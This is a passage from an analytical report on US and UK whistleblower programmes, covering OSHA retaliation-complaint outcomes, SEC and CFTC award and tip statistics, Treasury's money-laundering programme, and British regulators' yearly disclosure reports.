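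The share of workers who got something has stayed fairly close to a quarter, while the share of complaints found to have merit has fallen since 2011. Sarbanes-Oxley complaints fell by almost two-thirds between 2005 and 2023. Some financial whistleblowers may have gone straight to court instead, which the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allows in certain cases. The fall in nuclear complaints is harder to explain, because OSHA opened fewer of them in 2023 than in 2020 while reports to the NRC rose from 171 to 270. Nuclear employers may have punished fewer people, or more disputes may have ended in mediation or private deals before reaching OSHA.

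OSHA makes so few merit findings that the rate for any short period is unreliable. It made none in 703 Sarbanes-Oxley decisions from 2006 to 2008. In 2009 it made 15 in aviation, more than in the six years to 2023 combined, perhaps because one group of workers complained together. Over the whole 19 years, it found merit in 56 of 1,527 aviation decisions (3.7%), 17 of 766 nuclear power decisions (2.2%) and 40 of 3,459 Sarbanes-Oxley decisions (1.2%). These totals are sums from OSHA's tables, and they give better base rates than the six-year figures.

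### How new laws begin

Congress has kept adding to OSHA's list, which now has 25 laws. The next table covers OSHA's first three fiscal years of figures for seven laws that Congress passed between 2010 and 2021. The last three columns are sums.

| Law and fiscal years | Cases opened each year | Decisions | Merit findings | Settled |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Health insurance, 2010–12 | 4, 14, 14 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
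| Consumer finance, 2011–13 | 6, 14, 28 | 34 | 0 | 6 |
| Food safety, 2011–13 | 17, 22, 54 | 63 | 0 | 16 |
| Vehicle makers, 2013–15 | 1, 10, 7 | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| Tax, 2019–21 | 4, 29, 26 | 38 | 2 | 9 |
| Antitrust, 2021–23 | 5, 5, 5 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Money laundering, 2021–23 | 6, 10, 9 | 21 | 0 | 3 |

Two of the 212 decisions under the seven laws were merit findings. Including settlements, 20% of the decisions favoured the worker, not far below the rate for OSHA's whole programme (both rates are calculations).

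Some laws took effect partway through the first year counted, and workers need time to hear about a new right. These factors can't explain the low number of cases under the antitrust law, which covers a very large number of companies but drew only five cases in each of its first three years. Sarbanes-Oxley was the exception, drawing about 160 complaints a year from the start (calculated from the 470), after a famous scandal had brought it publicity.

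### Weak complaints

By 2010, the department had upheld 25 Sarbanes-Oxley claims and dismissed 1,066. In the Center for Public Integrity's *Federal bureaucracy dismisses most Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower claims*, published that year, corporate defence lawyers said that few complaints were upheld because most were weak.

The dismissal rate partly supports them. OSHA dismissed 57% of complaints in the six years to 2023, and workers withdrew another 16% (calculations). Many people also complain to the wrong agency. In fiscal 2025, OSHA received 14,125 complaints and opened 3,352 cases, according to its budget request for fiscal 2027. It has since changed its online form to redirect people whose complaints belong elsewhere. New complaints are falling, while the number of cases it opens has held steady.

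But a dismissal shows only that the investigator did not find enough evidence. Based on information from five regional offices, the GAO thought this was often the reason for dismissals. A dismissal reveals less about the complaint when the investigator did not look very hard, as was true of many investigators for a long time.

### Strong complaints that settle

An employer with a weak case has good reason to settle before OSHA finds that the employer retaliated. In the six years to 2023, there were about 23 settlements for every merit finding (a calculated figure).

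OSHA's policy encouraged settlement. In 2007, according to the GAO, staff tried to settle every complaint they believed had merit before sending it to the department's lawyers. At the time, OSHA counted both settlements and merit findings as "merit" cases, and about 95% of these were settlements. The merit findings in today's tables are therefore mostly cases in which settlement failed, so they are a poor measure of how many complaints investigators believed had merit.

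The parties often reach these settlements without OSHA. In 2007, OSHA staff were directly involved in about seven in ten settlements. The agency's "settled" and "settled other" categories split in the same proportion that year, so "settled other" probably means a private deal. From 2018 to 2023, "settled other" made up 91% of nuclear settlements and 79% of those under Sarbanes-Oxley, compared with 46% of workplace safety settlements (calculations). Nuclear and financial employers evidently prefer to settle these disputes without the agency.

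OSHA's records also somewhat overstated the number of settlements. The agency reported that 21% of the 1,864 complaints it closed in fiscal 2007 had ended in the worker's favour. When the GAO asked for the signed settlement agreements, OSHA could not produce 58 of them. Of the 371 cases recorded as settlements, 18 were withdrawals and five were dismissals, and the GAO could not determine the outcome of another 25. The GAO lowered the share that favoured the worker to 19%. That figure still includes the 25 unknown outcomes, and excluding them reduces it to 18% (a calculation).

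A settlement doesn't prove retaliation, because an employer may pay a few thousand dollars to avoid a larger legal bill. Judging by the settlement amounts, this seems to happen often under some laws.

| Law | Agreements with payments, fiscal 2007 | Average payment | Largest payment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | 35 | $133,575 | $775,000 |
| Nuclear | 2 | $70,176 | $132,352 |
| Aviation | 6 | $10,083 | $22,500 |
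| Workplace safety | 172 | $5,288 | $94,500 |

A company that pays $133,575 probably sees some risk of losing, though its executives also earn more and so can claim more in lost wages. An average of $5,288 could be a nuisance payment, or a few weeks' wages for someone who was in the right and needed the money quickly.

The real share of well-founded complaints could therefore be anywhere from 1% of decisions, if no settlement reflected real retaliation, to 25%, if every settlement did. Adding all the cases that workers moved to court raises the upper figure to 27% for all laws and 32% for Sarbanes-Oxley (calculations). These figures hold only if OSHA was right about every complaint it dismissed.

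### A process that fails workers

Auditors have given reasons to doubt that assumption. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Complainants Did Not Always Receive Appropriate Investigations Under the Whistleblower Protection Program* (2010) examined cases under three laws, including Sarbanes-Oxley. About 80% of investigations lacked at least one of eight essential elements, according to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA’s whistleblower program*. The Center for Public Integrity reported that investigators had apparently not tried to interview the worker's witnesses in 37% of the cases reviewed, and had worked entirely by phone or email in 46%. The auditors also warned that OSHA's settlement procedures might have left workers with less than they were due.

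An accountant who says that three colleagues heard her manager threaten her has a much weaker case if nobody contacts them. If her complaint is then dismissed, readers of the tables can't distinguish it from a baseless one.

A follow-up audit by the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2015) found that only 18% of case reviews were deficient, a large improvement. That figure is not quite comparable with the earlier audit's, because the follow-up checked for seven elements instead of eight, according to Safety+Health's *OIG recommends improvements for OSHA whistleblower protections*.

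These audits allow a rough test of whether careless investigations were the main reason for so few merit findings. If they were, better investigations should have produced more, but the merit share was 2.9% in fiscal 2009 and 2.3% in 2013, the main year covered by the second audit. Settlements rose from 20% of decisions to 26%, then fell to 23% a year later (all percentages are calculations). Employers may have settled more readily once investigators began calling witnesses, but any effect was modest.

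This test is limited because an auditor can check whether an investigator interviewed a witness but cannot easily check whether the investigator weighed the answer fairly. Between a third and a half of the investigators who answered a GAO survey said they had received no specific training on Sarbanes-Oxley or on AIR21, two of the laws OSHA considers most complex.

The improvement may not have reached every office either. In 2018 a whistleblower accused OSHA's Region IX, which includes California, of mishandling whistleblower cases. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Region IX Whistleblower Protection Program Complaints Were Not Complete or Timely* (2020) sampled complaints from October 2010 to September 2018 and reviewed 77 of the whistleblower's allegations. Whistleblower Network News' *OIG Clears OSHA Office of Misconduct but Documents Major Problems* reports that 96%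 of investigations lacked an essential element and 88% exceeded the legal time limit, although the auditors found no misconduct. The national figure for an overlapping period was 18%, compared with Region IX's 96%, so either Region IX was far worse than the rest or the auditors applied a stricter standard there.

Outcomes after a merit finding are also discouraging. In fiscal 2007, only 19 complaints reached that point without settling. OSHA sent orders to the employers in seven cases and referred the other 12 to the department's lawyers. According to an OSHA official, the lawyers took none of those to court, and all 12 ended in dismissal.

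All three explanations are partly right, but settlement matters most for interpreting the 1% rate, because it explains why the programme so rarely confirms retaliation even though a quarter of workers get something. Settlement can't explain the dismissals, which must result from some mixture of weak complaints and poor investigations. Nobody can determine the proportions from published figures. Independent reviewers would have to reinvestigate a random sample of dismissed complaints and interview the witnesses whom the original investigators left out.

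### Results on appeal

Appeals are the closest thing to an independent check on OSHA's findings, because judges disregard those findings and decide each case afresh. In fiscal 2007, judges closed 207 cases. About a third (71) ended in a settlement or a decision for the worker, compared with 19% at OSHA. Workers withdrew 34 cases and moved 21 to a federal court. Judges dismissed the remaining 81, including 21 because the appeal was late.

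Workers with stronger cases and better lawyers are more likely to appeal, so the higher rate doesn't prove that OSHA got those cases wrong. Employers also filed some of the appeals. Still, a dismissal by OSHA doesn't necessarily mean that a worker's complaint was hopeless.

Workers' prospects were worse at the next stage. Of 50 cases that the review board decided in 2007, it dismissed or denied 25, and in four it rejected a judge's decision for the worker. Four of the 50 ended in settlements.

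Workplace safety complaints went to an internal committee instead, which could uphold the dismissal of a complaint or send the case back to the regional office, but could not reverse the dismissal. The committee denied 68 of the 69 appeals it received in 2007, and the worker in the remaining case gave up during a second investigation.

Appeals also take a long time. Judges took an average of nine months, and one Sarbanes-Oxley case took about three years. At the review board, the quickest of ten aviation cases took 15 months and the slowest five and a half years. A mechanic who complained within a week of losing his job could easily have found another, or left the industry, before the final decision.

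### Staff and delays

In 2008, OSHA's investigators had an average of 16 open cases each, while regional officials thought 5 to 12 was manageable. Sarbanes-Oxley cases took the most work. Officials' estimates ranged from two to six times the work of a workplace safety case, because investigators had to learn financial terms and deal with more lawyers.

By early 2020, OSHA was taking an average of 279 days to close an investigation, up from 238 in the 2015 audit, according to Law360's *Key OSHA Virus Whistleblower Insights From Watchdog Audit*. Most of the additional complaints during the pandemic came under the workplace safety law, which sets a limit of 90 days.

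The average age of OSHA's open investigations fell from 187 days in fiscal 2024 to 151 in 2025, after special teams worked through the oldest cases. This measures how long unfinished cases have been waiting, so it isn't comparable with the 279 days. OSHA's target for 2026 is 260 days, which suggests it does not expect the improvement to last. It also plans to complete 2,574 cases that year, down from 3,245.

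*Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, by Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that advises employers, says that OSHA's whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025. Both numbers are in OSHA's budget request, but another table in the same request lists the actual figure for 2025 as 141. The fall was therefore about 21% or about 3%, depending on which 2025 figure is correct.

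### No outcomes after 2023

The most recent figures on outcomes under each law are for fiscal 2023. In May 2026, OSHA's *Data and Statistics* page still presented that year as the latest, and OSHA's entry in the federal data catalogue, updated in March 2026, linked to the 2023 tables. The budget request shows how many cases were opened and completed in 2025, but not how many ended in merit findings, settlements or dismissals.

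The merit share in 2023 was the lowest since at least 2005. There are no newer figures to show whether that was one poor year or the start of a lower rate, or how many retaliation complaints from Boeing and its suppliers succeeded after the door-plug accident in January 2024.

### A proposed move

The Trump administration wants to move enforcement of 24 of OSHA's 25 whistleblower laws, including Sarbanes-Oxley, AIR21 and the nuclear law, to a new Office of Civil Rights in the Labor Department. OSHA would keep only workplace safety complaints, and 38 of its 114 whistleblower staff would move to the new office. That office would also enforce rules that bar federal contractors from discriminating against veterans and disabled workers.

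OSHA says the other laws have slowed its work on workplace safety. Those laws account for about 30% of complaints, and the new office would get 33% of the staff (calculated). The law firm Conn Maciel Carey considers that share of staff roughly in line with the workload.

The move would probably leave too few investigators for the 24 laws, if the officials who spoke to the GAO were right about Sarbanes-Oxley and the other laws are similar. If an average case under the 24 laws takes only twice as much work as a workplace safety case, those laws make up about 46% of the total workload, by this report's calculation. The move would then speed up workplace safety cases partly by understaffing the rest. But a smaller group that handled only these laws might learn them better, which would address one of the GAO's main criticisms.

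The plan is part of the president's budget for fiscal 2027, which would cut the Labor Department's funding by 26%. Congress resisted similar cuts the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Doubles Down on Labor Department Budget Cuts for 2027* (2026).

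## Rewards for reports to US financial regulators, 2010 to 2026

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, after the financial crisis. By then the SEC had failed to act on repeated warnings from Harry Markopolos, an outside analyst, about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. The Act required the SEC and the much smaller Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures and other derivatives, to pay for useful information. Reporting to them is far easier than bringing a qui tam suit, because a person fills in a form, which the SEC calls a tip, and does not have to go to court.

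### What earns a reward

A whistleblower must give the SEC the information voluntarily, which means before the agency or certain other authorities ask them about the subject. The information must also be original, meaning that it comes from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis. Outsiders can therefore qualify, and a short seller who works out from public accounts that a company's sales are impossible may earn as much as the company's bookkeeper.

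The information must then lead to a successful enforcement action, either by prompting an investigation or by adding significantly to an open one. The $1 million threshold applies to the sanctions the SEC obtains, but the reward is 10% to 30% of the money it collects. If the SEC orders a company to pay $20 million and collects $12 million, the reward would be between $1.2 million and $3.6 million. Since December 2020 the SEC has normally paid the full 30% when the largest possible award is $5 million or less, so the whistleblower in this example could expect $3.6 million.

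That presumption doesn't apply if the person took part in the wrongdoing, waited unreasonably long to report it or interfered with the employer's own compliance system. The SEC says that in fiscal 2025 it reduced eight awards for delay, four for involvement in the misconduct and none for interference. Employees don't have to report internally first, but doing so can increase the size of larger awards.

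Once a case ends with large enough sanctions, the SEC posts a notice and people can apply for a share. Staff make a preliminary recommendation, then the commission issues a final order. Rewards come from a fund financed by penalties, so they do not reduce what harmed investors get back.

*SEC Whistleblower Represented by Silver Law Group* (Silver Law Group and Law Firm of David R. Chase, 2026) describes one such case. The firms' client reported an alleged scheme to manipulate securities, and the SEC opened an investigation that took several years and ended in a settlement of more than $75 million. The client received $19.95 million, which works out to at most 27% of the settlement. The lawyers say the SEC didn't know about the scheme before the tip. They have an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because the tip started the investigation.

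### Sixteen fiscal years of tips

The table covers the SEC's programme from August 2011, when its rules took effect, seven weeks before the end of the fiscal year. The rows up to 2022 give the SEC's yearly counts, and most of the later figures also appear in National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* and Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Tips | People granted awards | Awards ($m, rounded) |
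|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2011 (seven weeks) | 334 | 0 | 0 |
| 2012 | 3,001 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 2015 | 3,923 | 8 | 37 |
| 2018 | 5,282 | 13 | 168 |
| 2020 | 6,911 | 39 | 175 |
| 2021 | 12,210 | 108 | 564 |
| 2022 | 12,322 | 103 | 229 |
| 2023 | 18,354 | 68 | 600 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | 47 | 255 |
| 2025 | 27,000 | 48 | 60 |
| 2026 | 26,000 | 65 | 158 |

In its first seven weeks, the SEC programme received tips at a rate of about 2,400 a year (a calculated figure), not far below the 3,001 it received in its first full year. Investors and employees already knew the SEC, and law firms had a reason to find clients as soon as the rules took effect. The number of tips then grew slowly for most of a decade.

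Rewards came much more slowly than tips. The SEC made its first award in August 2012, a year after the rules took effect and two years after the Act. It paid nearly $50,000, or 30% of the roughly $150,000 collected by then in a case with sanctions above $1 million. By the end of 2012, the SEC had received more than 3,300 tips and made only that one award.

Awards also vary widely from year to year. In 2023 a single award of $279 million made up nearly half the total. In 2024 two people shared about $98 million, according to Phillips and Cohen, a firm that represents whistleblowers. Excluding those two, the average award that year falls from $5.4 million to about $3.5 million (calculations). The 2025 average was about $1.25 million, although almost the same number of people received awards.

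### Two people and half the inbox

Tips doubled between 2022 and 2024, mostly because of two people rather than a wider surge in reported fraud or public interest in rewards. According to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*, the two sent about 7,000 tips in fiscal 2023 and 14,000 in 2024. The SEC attributes about 12,000 of the 2025 tips to the same pair. The last column below is a calculation for 2025.

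| Fiscal year | All tips | From the two people | From everyone else |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 18,354 | about 7,000 | about 11,000 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | over 14,000 | about 11,000 |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | about 12,000 | about 15,000 |

The total is misleading in both years. It rose by 36% in 2024, when everyone else sent roughly as many tips as before, and by only 8% in 2025, when tips from everyone else rose by about 36% (all percentages are calculated).

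The 2026 total of about 26,000 tips isn't enough to tell whether tips from people other than those two rose or fell. If the two sent as many as in 2025, everyone else sent about 14,000, slightly fewer than the year before. If the two sent none, everyone else sent all of them, a rise of more than 70%.

In 2025, 28% of tips to the SEC concerned market manipulation, 27% fraudulent offerings of investments, 11% company disclosures and accounts, and 7% crypto assets. The people who send tips choose these categories themselves. Two people sent 44% of all the tips (a calculation), so their choices may distort the percentages if these cover every tip.

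### Awards as a share of tips

In fiscal 2025 the SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in 31 enforcement actions. It issued final orders denying awards to 275 people.

Dividing 48 by 27,000 gives 0.18%, but this is not the share of tips that the SEC acted on, mainly because the people who received awards had mostly sent their tips years earlier. If their tips had typically arrived in 2020, when the SEC received 6,911, dividing 48 by that number would give about 0.7%. Even this assumes that all the awarded tips came from one year.

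The SEC's accounts show a further delay between award and payment. The fund paid out $170 million in 2025, nearly three times the amount newly awarded. The sum still owed to whistleblowers fell by $105 million, so by our calculation at least that much of the year's payments was for awards made in earlier years.

The units don't match either. The SEC counts each member of a group that reports together, and it counts one person twice if they receive awards in two final orders. Several people can also send separate tips about the same fraud. In a CFTC case in November 2026, 14 of the 20 people who applied for an award for one enforcement action shared more than $11 million (Jarvis, 2026, *CFTC Grants $11M To 14 Whistleblowers In Fraud Case*).

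Many useful tips can never earn an award. The SEC may use a tip to stop a small fraud before it grows, or to drop an unproductive line of inquiry.

A better measure would be the number of tips that opened an investigation or helped with one. The SEC used to publish something close to this. In its yearly reports in the mid-2010s, it said it was tracking several hundred matters in which a tip had opened an inquiry or had gone to staff working on an existing one. This suggests that the SEC used many more tips than the handful of awards in those years would indicate. But dividing this count by a year's tips wouldn't give the share that were used, because the matters had built up over several years and the count included tips that staff had only been asked to consider.

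The SEC's caseload gives a rough check on the share of tips that staff used. In fiscal 2025 the SEC closed 1,095 investigations without taking enforcement action, according to Orrick (2026), a law firm. It also filed 303 stand-alone actions, which exclude follow-on proceedings and routine cases about late filings. Together these make about 1,400, or 9% of the tips from people other than the two repeat filers (calculations). The true share could be higher, since one investigation may draw on several tips, or lower, since many investigations begin without one. But the SEC evidently can't investigate each of 15,000 tips separately.

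### Why the SEC refuses awards

About 15% of the people who received a final decision in 2025 got an award, according to a calculation from that year's figures. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* gives 15.6%, down from 34.5% in 2024.

These percentages are based on decisions about claims for money, not on whether tips were correct. Anyone can claim once the SEC posts a notice about a case. Some claimants fail because they never sent their information to the SEC, others because the enforcement staff in that case never received or used it, and others because they sent it only after investigators had asked them for it. A claim can fail for any of these reasons even if the claimant was right about the fraud.

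Some claims for rewards have no chance of success. The SEC can permanently bar a person who submits three or more frivolous claims, and it barred five people in 2025. If one of them had applied in dozens of cases, the number of unsuccessful claims would reflect that person's persistence more than the programme's quality.

That doesn't explain the whole decline. Between 21 April and 15 July 2025, the SEC issued 31 consecutive orders denying awards to at least 55 claimants, the longest such run in the programme's history, according to Mondaq's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Slow Amid Record Denials and Heightened Scrutiny* (2025). Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the agency then rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026. Lawyers for whistleblowers began to suspect that the SEC had lost interest in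 the programme. Constantine Cannon, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, complained that the SEC had almost stopped promoting it and had made its annual report hard to find on its website.

Awards picked up later in fiscal 2026, and by the end of September the SEC had awarded more than $158 million to 65 people. There was some sign of this in the 2025 figures, which showed that staff had already recommended awards in 82 preliminary decisions. Phillips and Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026) quotes Sean McKessy, the first head of the SEC's whistleblower office and now a partner at the firm, who saw reason for "cautious optimism". He was right, although his firm's income depends on these awards.

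Partway through the year, Whistleblower Network News counted $88 million in awards to 25 people, an average of $3.5 million, which is nearly three times the 2025 average (calculations). It also wrote that the average award had reached a historic low, which these figures contradict. The claim might be true of a typical award, if a few large ones raised the average.

A claimant can challenge a refusal in court. In May 2026 a federal appeal court in Washington ordered the SEC to reconsider the claim of an anonymous man whose information had led to a successful action (Corso, 2026, *DC Circ. Says SEC Whistleblower Denial Doesn't Pass Muster*). The SEC had refused him an award on public-interest grounds, and the judges found its explanation inadequate. He would have appeared in the statistics as a denied claimant even though his tip was useful.

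Future awards may be smaller even if the quality of tips doesn't change, because awards are a share of the money the SEC collects. The SEC obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026, but a court treated $235 million of that as already satisfied in another case, leaving $860 million. If the SEC collected all of it and a whistleblower earned the full 30% in every case, awards would total $258 million (our calculation), less than half the amount awarded in 2023. Awards for related cases brought by other agencies could add to this, but most cases will have no eligible whistleblower.

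Tips have not fallen much so far. Advocates quoted by Whistleblower Network News warn that repeated refusals will discourage insiders. This is reasonable, since an employee deciding whether to risk a career can read the same figures. The total for 2026 can't test that warning, because a few hundred well-placed employees could stay silent without visibly changing a total of 26,000 tips.

### A smaller twin at the CFTC

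The same Act created the CFTC programme, which pays the same percentages above the same threshold and took effect a couple of months after the SEC's, so the two are useful to compare. In fiscal 2012, its first year, the CFTC received 58 tips, about one for every 52 the SEC received (calculated from the two totals).

The reward can't explain that gap. Far more people own shares or work for listed companies than trade derivatives, and the CFTC was less well known than the SEC. Tips to the CFTC then grew faster, passing 1,500 a year in fiscal 2022, 26 times the first-year figure, while tips to the SEC roughly quadrupled. The CFTC still received only about an eighth as many tips as the SEC (calculations).

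The CFTC made its first award, of about $240,000, in May 2014. It has since awarded over $580 million in connection with more than $5.1 billion in sanctions, according to A&O Shearman's *CFTC Adopts 30 Percent Presumption For Smaller Whistleblower Awards* (2026). The SEC has awarded more than $2 billion.

In fiscal 2026 the CFTC awarded over $193 million, more than the SEC did. This probably wasn't a record in dollars, although Phillips and Cohen call it a record year, because the CFTC granted a single award of nearly $200 million in October 2021. By this report's calculation, that award and the fiscal 2026 awards make up about two-thirds of all the money the programme has ever awarded. More than $150 million of the 2026 total came from ten awards announced together in September, three days after the agency approved new rules. A few years of CFTC figures are therefore almost useless for forecasting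 a typical year's awards.

The CFTC's new rules, in force since 16 October 2026, copy the SEC's presumption that smaller awards should be 30% of the money collected. The presumption applies when the CFTC collects up to about $16.66 million. According to National Law Review's *CFTC Final Rule Establishes 30% Presumption for Some Whistleblower Awards* (2026), the CFTC expects the change to cover about 82% of successful claims and to free staff for larger ones. Past awards suggest that staff time matters, because the long wait for a decision is one of the programme's main drawbacks for potential whistleblowers.

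### Money laundering and a slow start

Congress created the Treasury's programme for reports of money laundering in January 2021. The law set a maximum reward of 30% but no minimum, so the Treasury could have paid a successful whistleblower almost nothing. It also set aside no separate fund for payments. In December 2022, Congress set a minimum of 10%, created a fund and extended the programme to breaches of economic sanctions.

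The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which runs the programme, had received more than 270 tips by early 2024. That three-year total is lower than the number the SEC's programme received in its first seven weeks. By the end of 2024, four years after the first law, the network had announced no awards. The two Dodd-Frank programmes made their first awards after about two and four years.

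Retaliation complaints under the same law also started slowly. The likely reason for the slow start is that lawyers hesitated to take clients to a programme with no guaranteed reward and no detailed rules. Potential whistleblowers may also not have heard of it. A shortage of potential whistleblowers can't be the reason, because banks employ very large numbers of people who look for money laundering.

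### Agreements that silence staff

In 2011 the SEC adopted Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, including by using a confidentiality agreement or threatening to enforce one. The SEC adopted the rule because a reward is little use to employees who believe they have signed away the right to claim it.

The SEC brought the first case in 2015, against KBR, an engineering company. KBR required witnesses in its internal investigations to sign a statement warning that they could be fired for discussing the matter without the legal department's permission. The SEC knew of no employee whom the statement had stopped from reporting. KBR paid $130,000 and changed the wording.

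Penalties later grew. In 2023 D. E. Shaw, an investment firm, paid $10 million for withholding deferred pay from departing employees until they declared that they had filed no complaints with a government agency. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million for asking clients who received credits or settlements to sign agreements that let them answer the SEC's questions but not contact the agency on their own initiative.

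In many of these cases, as in KBR's, there was no evidence that anyone had been silenced (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2025). The rule would achieve little if the SEC had to find an actual victim, because the people an agreement silences most effectively never contact the agency. Companies may still find enforcement in such cases harsh.

This also makes silencing much easier to prove than retaliation, because the agreement itself is the evidence, just as a falsified record is in the NRC's investigations.

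The SEC can also bring its own retaliation cases against employers. It first did so in 2014 against Paradigm Capital Management, a hedge fund adviser that had removed its head trader from his normal duties after learning that he had reported improper trades. The firm and its owner paid $2.2 million to settle charges about both the trades and the retaliation. The SEC has brought few such cases since. Employees can also sue under Dodd-Frank for double back pay, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that they must first have reported to the SEC. An employee who reports only to a manager has to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley, under which OSHA finds merit in about 1% of decisions. The ruling therefore gives employees a reason to go to the SEC early.

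### Useful insiders and useless tips

Supporters of rewards say they bring in insiders with evidence no regulator could find alone. The SEC's figures are consistent with this. Around 2020, it said that 60% to 70% of award recipients were current or former insiders, and that most of these had first raised the problem inside their organisation. Some awards for fiscal 2025 are also consistent with the supporters' claim. Employees who worked together to expose their employer's false claims about an investment project received more than $4.5 million. Another group shared about $12 million after their repeated meetings with SEC staff led the agency to widen its investigation and the charges.

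*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018), by Andrew Call and three colleagues, matched government records of employees' allegations with enforcement cases about false financial statements. Cases with a whistleblower ended in larger penalties for companies and their staff, and in longer prison sentences for executives. Regulators also began enforcement proceedings sooner in these cases.

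Part of that association may exist because employees are more likely to report serious frauds, which would attract heavier penalties anyway. Statistical controls for the size of a fraud can reduce this problem but not remove it. More importantly, most of the cases date from before the SEC's rewards could have had any effect. The study is therefore good evidence that insiders help regulators, but much weaker evidence that paying them produces more help. The appeal-court rulings that raised qui tam rewards are a better test of the effect of payment, and they led to about 7% more suits.

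Critics who call the SEC's tips mostly noise also have a case, and the two repeat filers are their strongest evidence. But the direct cost of those filers may be quite small. If staff spent ten minutes on each of the 12,000 tips in 2025, they would need about 2,000 hours, or roughly one employee's year. At an hour each, the tips would occupy six or seven employees for a year (calculations). The SEC could recover either cost many times over from one large case that it would otherwise have missed.

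The finding that higher rewards did not weaken qui tam suits may not apply to tips. A qui tam suit usually requires a lawyer, who expects to be paid from the proceeds and so turns away hopeless cases. At the SEC, only people who want to remain anonymous need a lawyer. Everyone else can send as many forms as they like, and writing a plausible one is getting easier. Lawyers interviewed for *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) said that artificial intelligence is producing a surge of tips, though they thought some might eventually become compelling cases. The SEC is also using AI to look for leads. It says a new group doing this had reviewed numerous tips and complaints and produced more than a dozen investigations by November 2026.

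Rewards seem to bring in a small number of very valuable reports and a great many useless ones. The valuable reports justify the programme financially, since the awards are a fraction of the sanctions collected. The useless ones make the number of tips a bad measure of success and good sorting essential, because a valuable tip is useless if nobody recognises it. The SEC failed to act on the detailed warnings about Madoff that Markopolos sent for years without any promise of a reward, even though it had far fewer tips to read then.

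## One reporting duty for British regulators, 2017 to 2026

Britain protects whistleblowers in nuclear power, medicines, aviation and finance under a single law, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, and the main regulators of those industries don't pay for reports. Since April 2017 nearly every prescribed person has had to publish yearly figures on the reports it receives from workers. This common rule allows a somewhat fairer comparison between industries than is possible in the United States, where each agency designed its own statistics. The comparison is still limited because each British regulator decides what counts as action.

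### What the rule requires

Under *The Prescribed Persons (Reports on Disclosures of Information) Regulations 2017*, the reporting year starts on 1 April, and the regulator must publish its report within six months of the year's end. The Bank of England's latest yearly report, *Prescribed Persons (Reports on Disclosures of Information) Regulations 2017* (2026), lists what the law requires. A regulator must give the number of disclosures that it reasonably believes qualify for protection and fall within its remit, and the number on which it decided to take further action. It must also summarise the action it took and explain how the disclosures affected its work.

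The rule covers only workers and excludes reports they make on their employer's behalf. The NRC counts such reports, so a British total should be lower than an American one for the same number of problems.

The further-action figure can also miss reports made late in the year, because it covers only disclosures that arrived during the year and on which the regulator decided to act in the same year. Suppose a bank employee writes to a regulator on 25 March, and on 20 April, after the reporting year has ended, the staff decide to visit the bank. Read literally, the rule leaves the report out of both years' figures, because the regulator had not decided to act by the end of the first year and the report did not arrive in the second. The regulator can still describe the visit in its summary.

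Protect, a charity that advises whistleblowers, reviewed the yearly reports and found mixed compliance. Many regulators gave only generic or vague statements about what the disclosures had achieved. This is partly because the law forbids regulators to publish anything that would identify the worker or the employer. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a regulator's visit or letter fixed the problem.

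### The four industries side by side

Finance has two main regulators. The FCA supervises how firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of about 1,300 banks, insurers and large investment firms. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) covers nuclear sites. It meets the 2017 duty by publishing its whistleblowing figures in its annual report and accounts rather than in a separate report, as it explained in answer to a freedom of information request (ONR, 2020).

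The clearest figures for the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also come from a freedom of information response, the MHRA's *Freedom of Information request (FOI 22/828)* (2024), and they stop in June 2022. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) explains on its website what it accepts as whistleblowing but gives no yearly count there.

In the table, the percentages for the PRA and the ONR are calculations.

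| Regulator | Period | Reports | Share acted on | What "acted on" means here |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| FCA | 2025/26 | 1,375 | 42% of 1,252 closed | Any direct step, from a request for information to enforcement |
| PRA and Bank of England | 2025/26 | 257 | 7% of all, 10% of those finished | The report allowed supervisors to manage a potential risk |
| ONR | 2025/26 | 35 | 16% of 19 closed | Enforcement, or an investigation that led to a prosecution |
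| MHRA | 2021 | 101 | Not given | Not defined; staff sort reports by the team that handles them |
| CAA | – | Not given | Not given | Not defined; staff decide whether to investigate |

The report counts also cover different things. The FCA includes some reports that may not meet the legal definition of a protected disclosure, to encourage people to come forward. The Bank assessed 271 reports and left out 14, seven of them because the person was not legally a whistleblower.

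The two financial regulators also count many of the same reports. Of the 257 reports counted by the PRA and Bank, the FCA had passed on 176, whistleblowers had sent 35 to both the PRA and the FCA, and the PRA had forwarded 30 to the FCA. The FCA did not receive the other 16. Adding the two regulators' totals gives 1,632 reports about British finance, but without duplicates the number is probably closer to 1,400 (both figures are calculations).

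The difference between 42% and 7% is more interesting because the FCA also handled much of the PRA's caseload. A report that a lender misled its customers may justify an FCA visit without helping the PRA judge whether the lender is solvent. The definitions matter at least as much, because the FCA counts a step that its staff took, such as asking a firm for documents, while the PRA and Bank count reports that helped supervisors deal with a risk. The PRA and Bank set aside 94 reports as intelligence they couldn't use yet and another 57 as low value, and 89 were still open.

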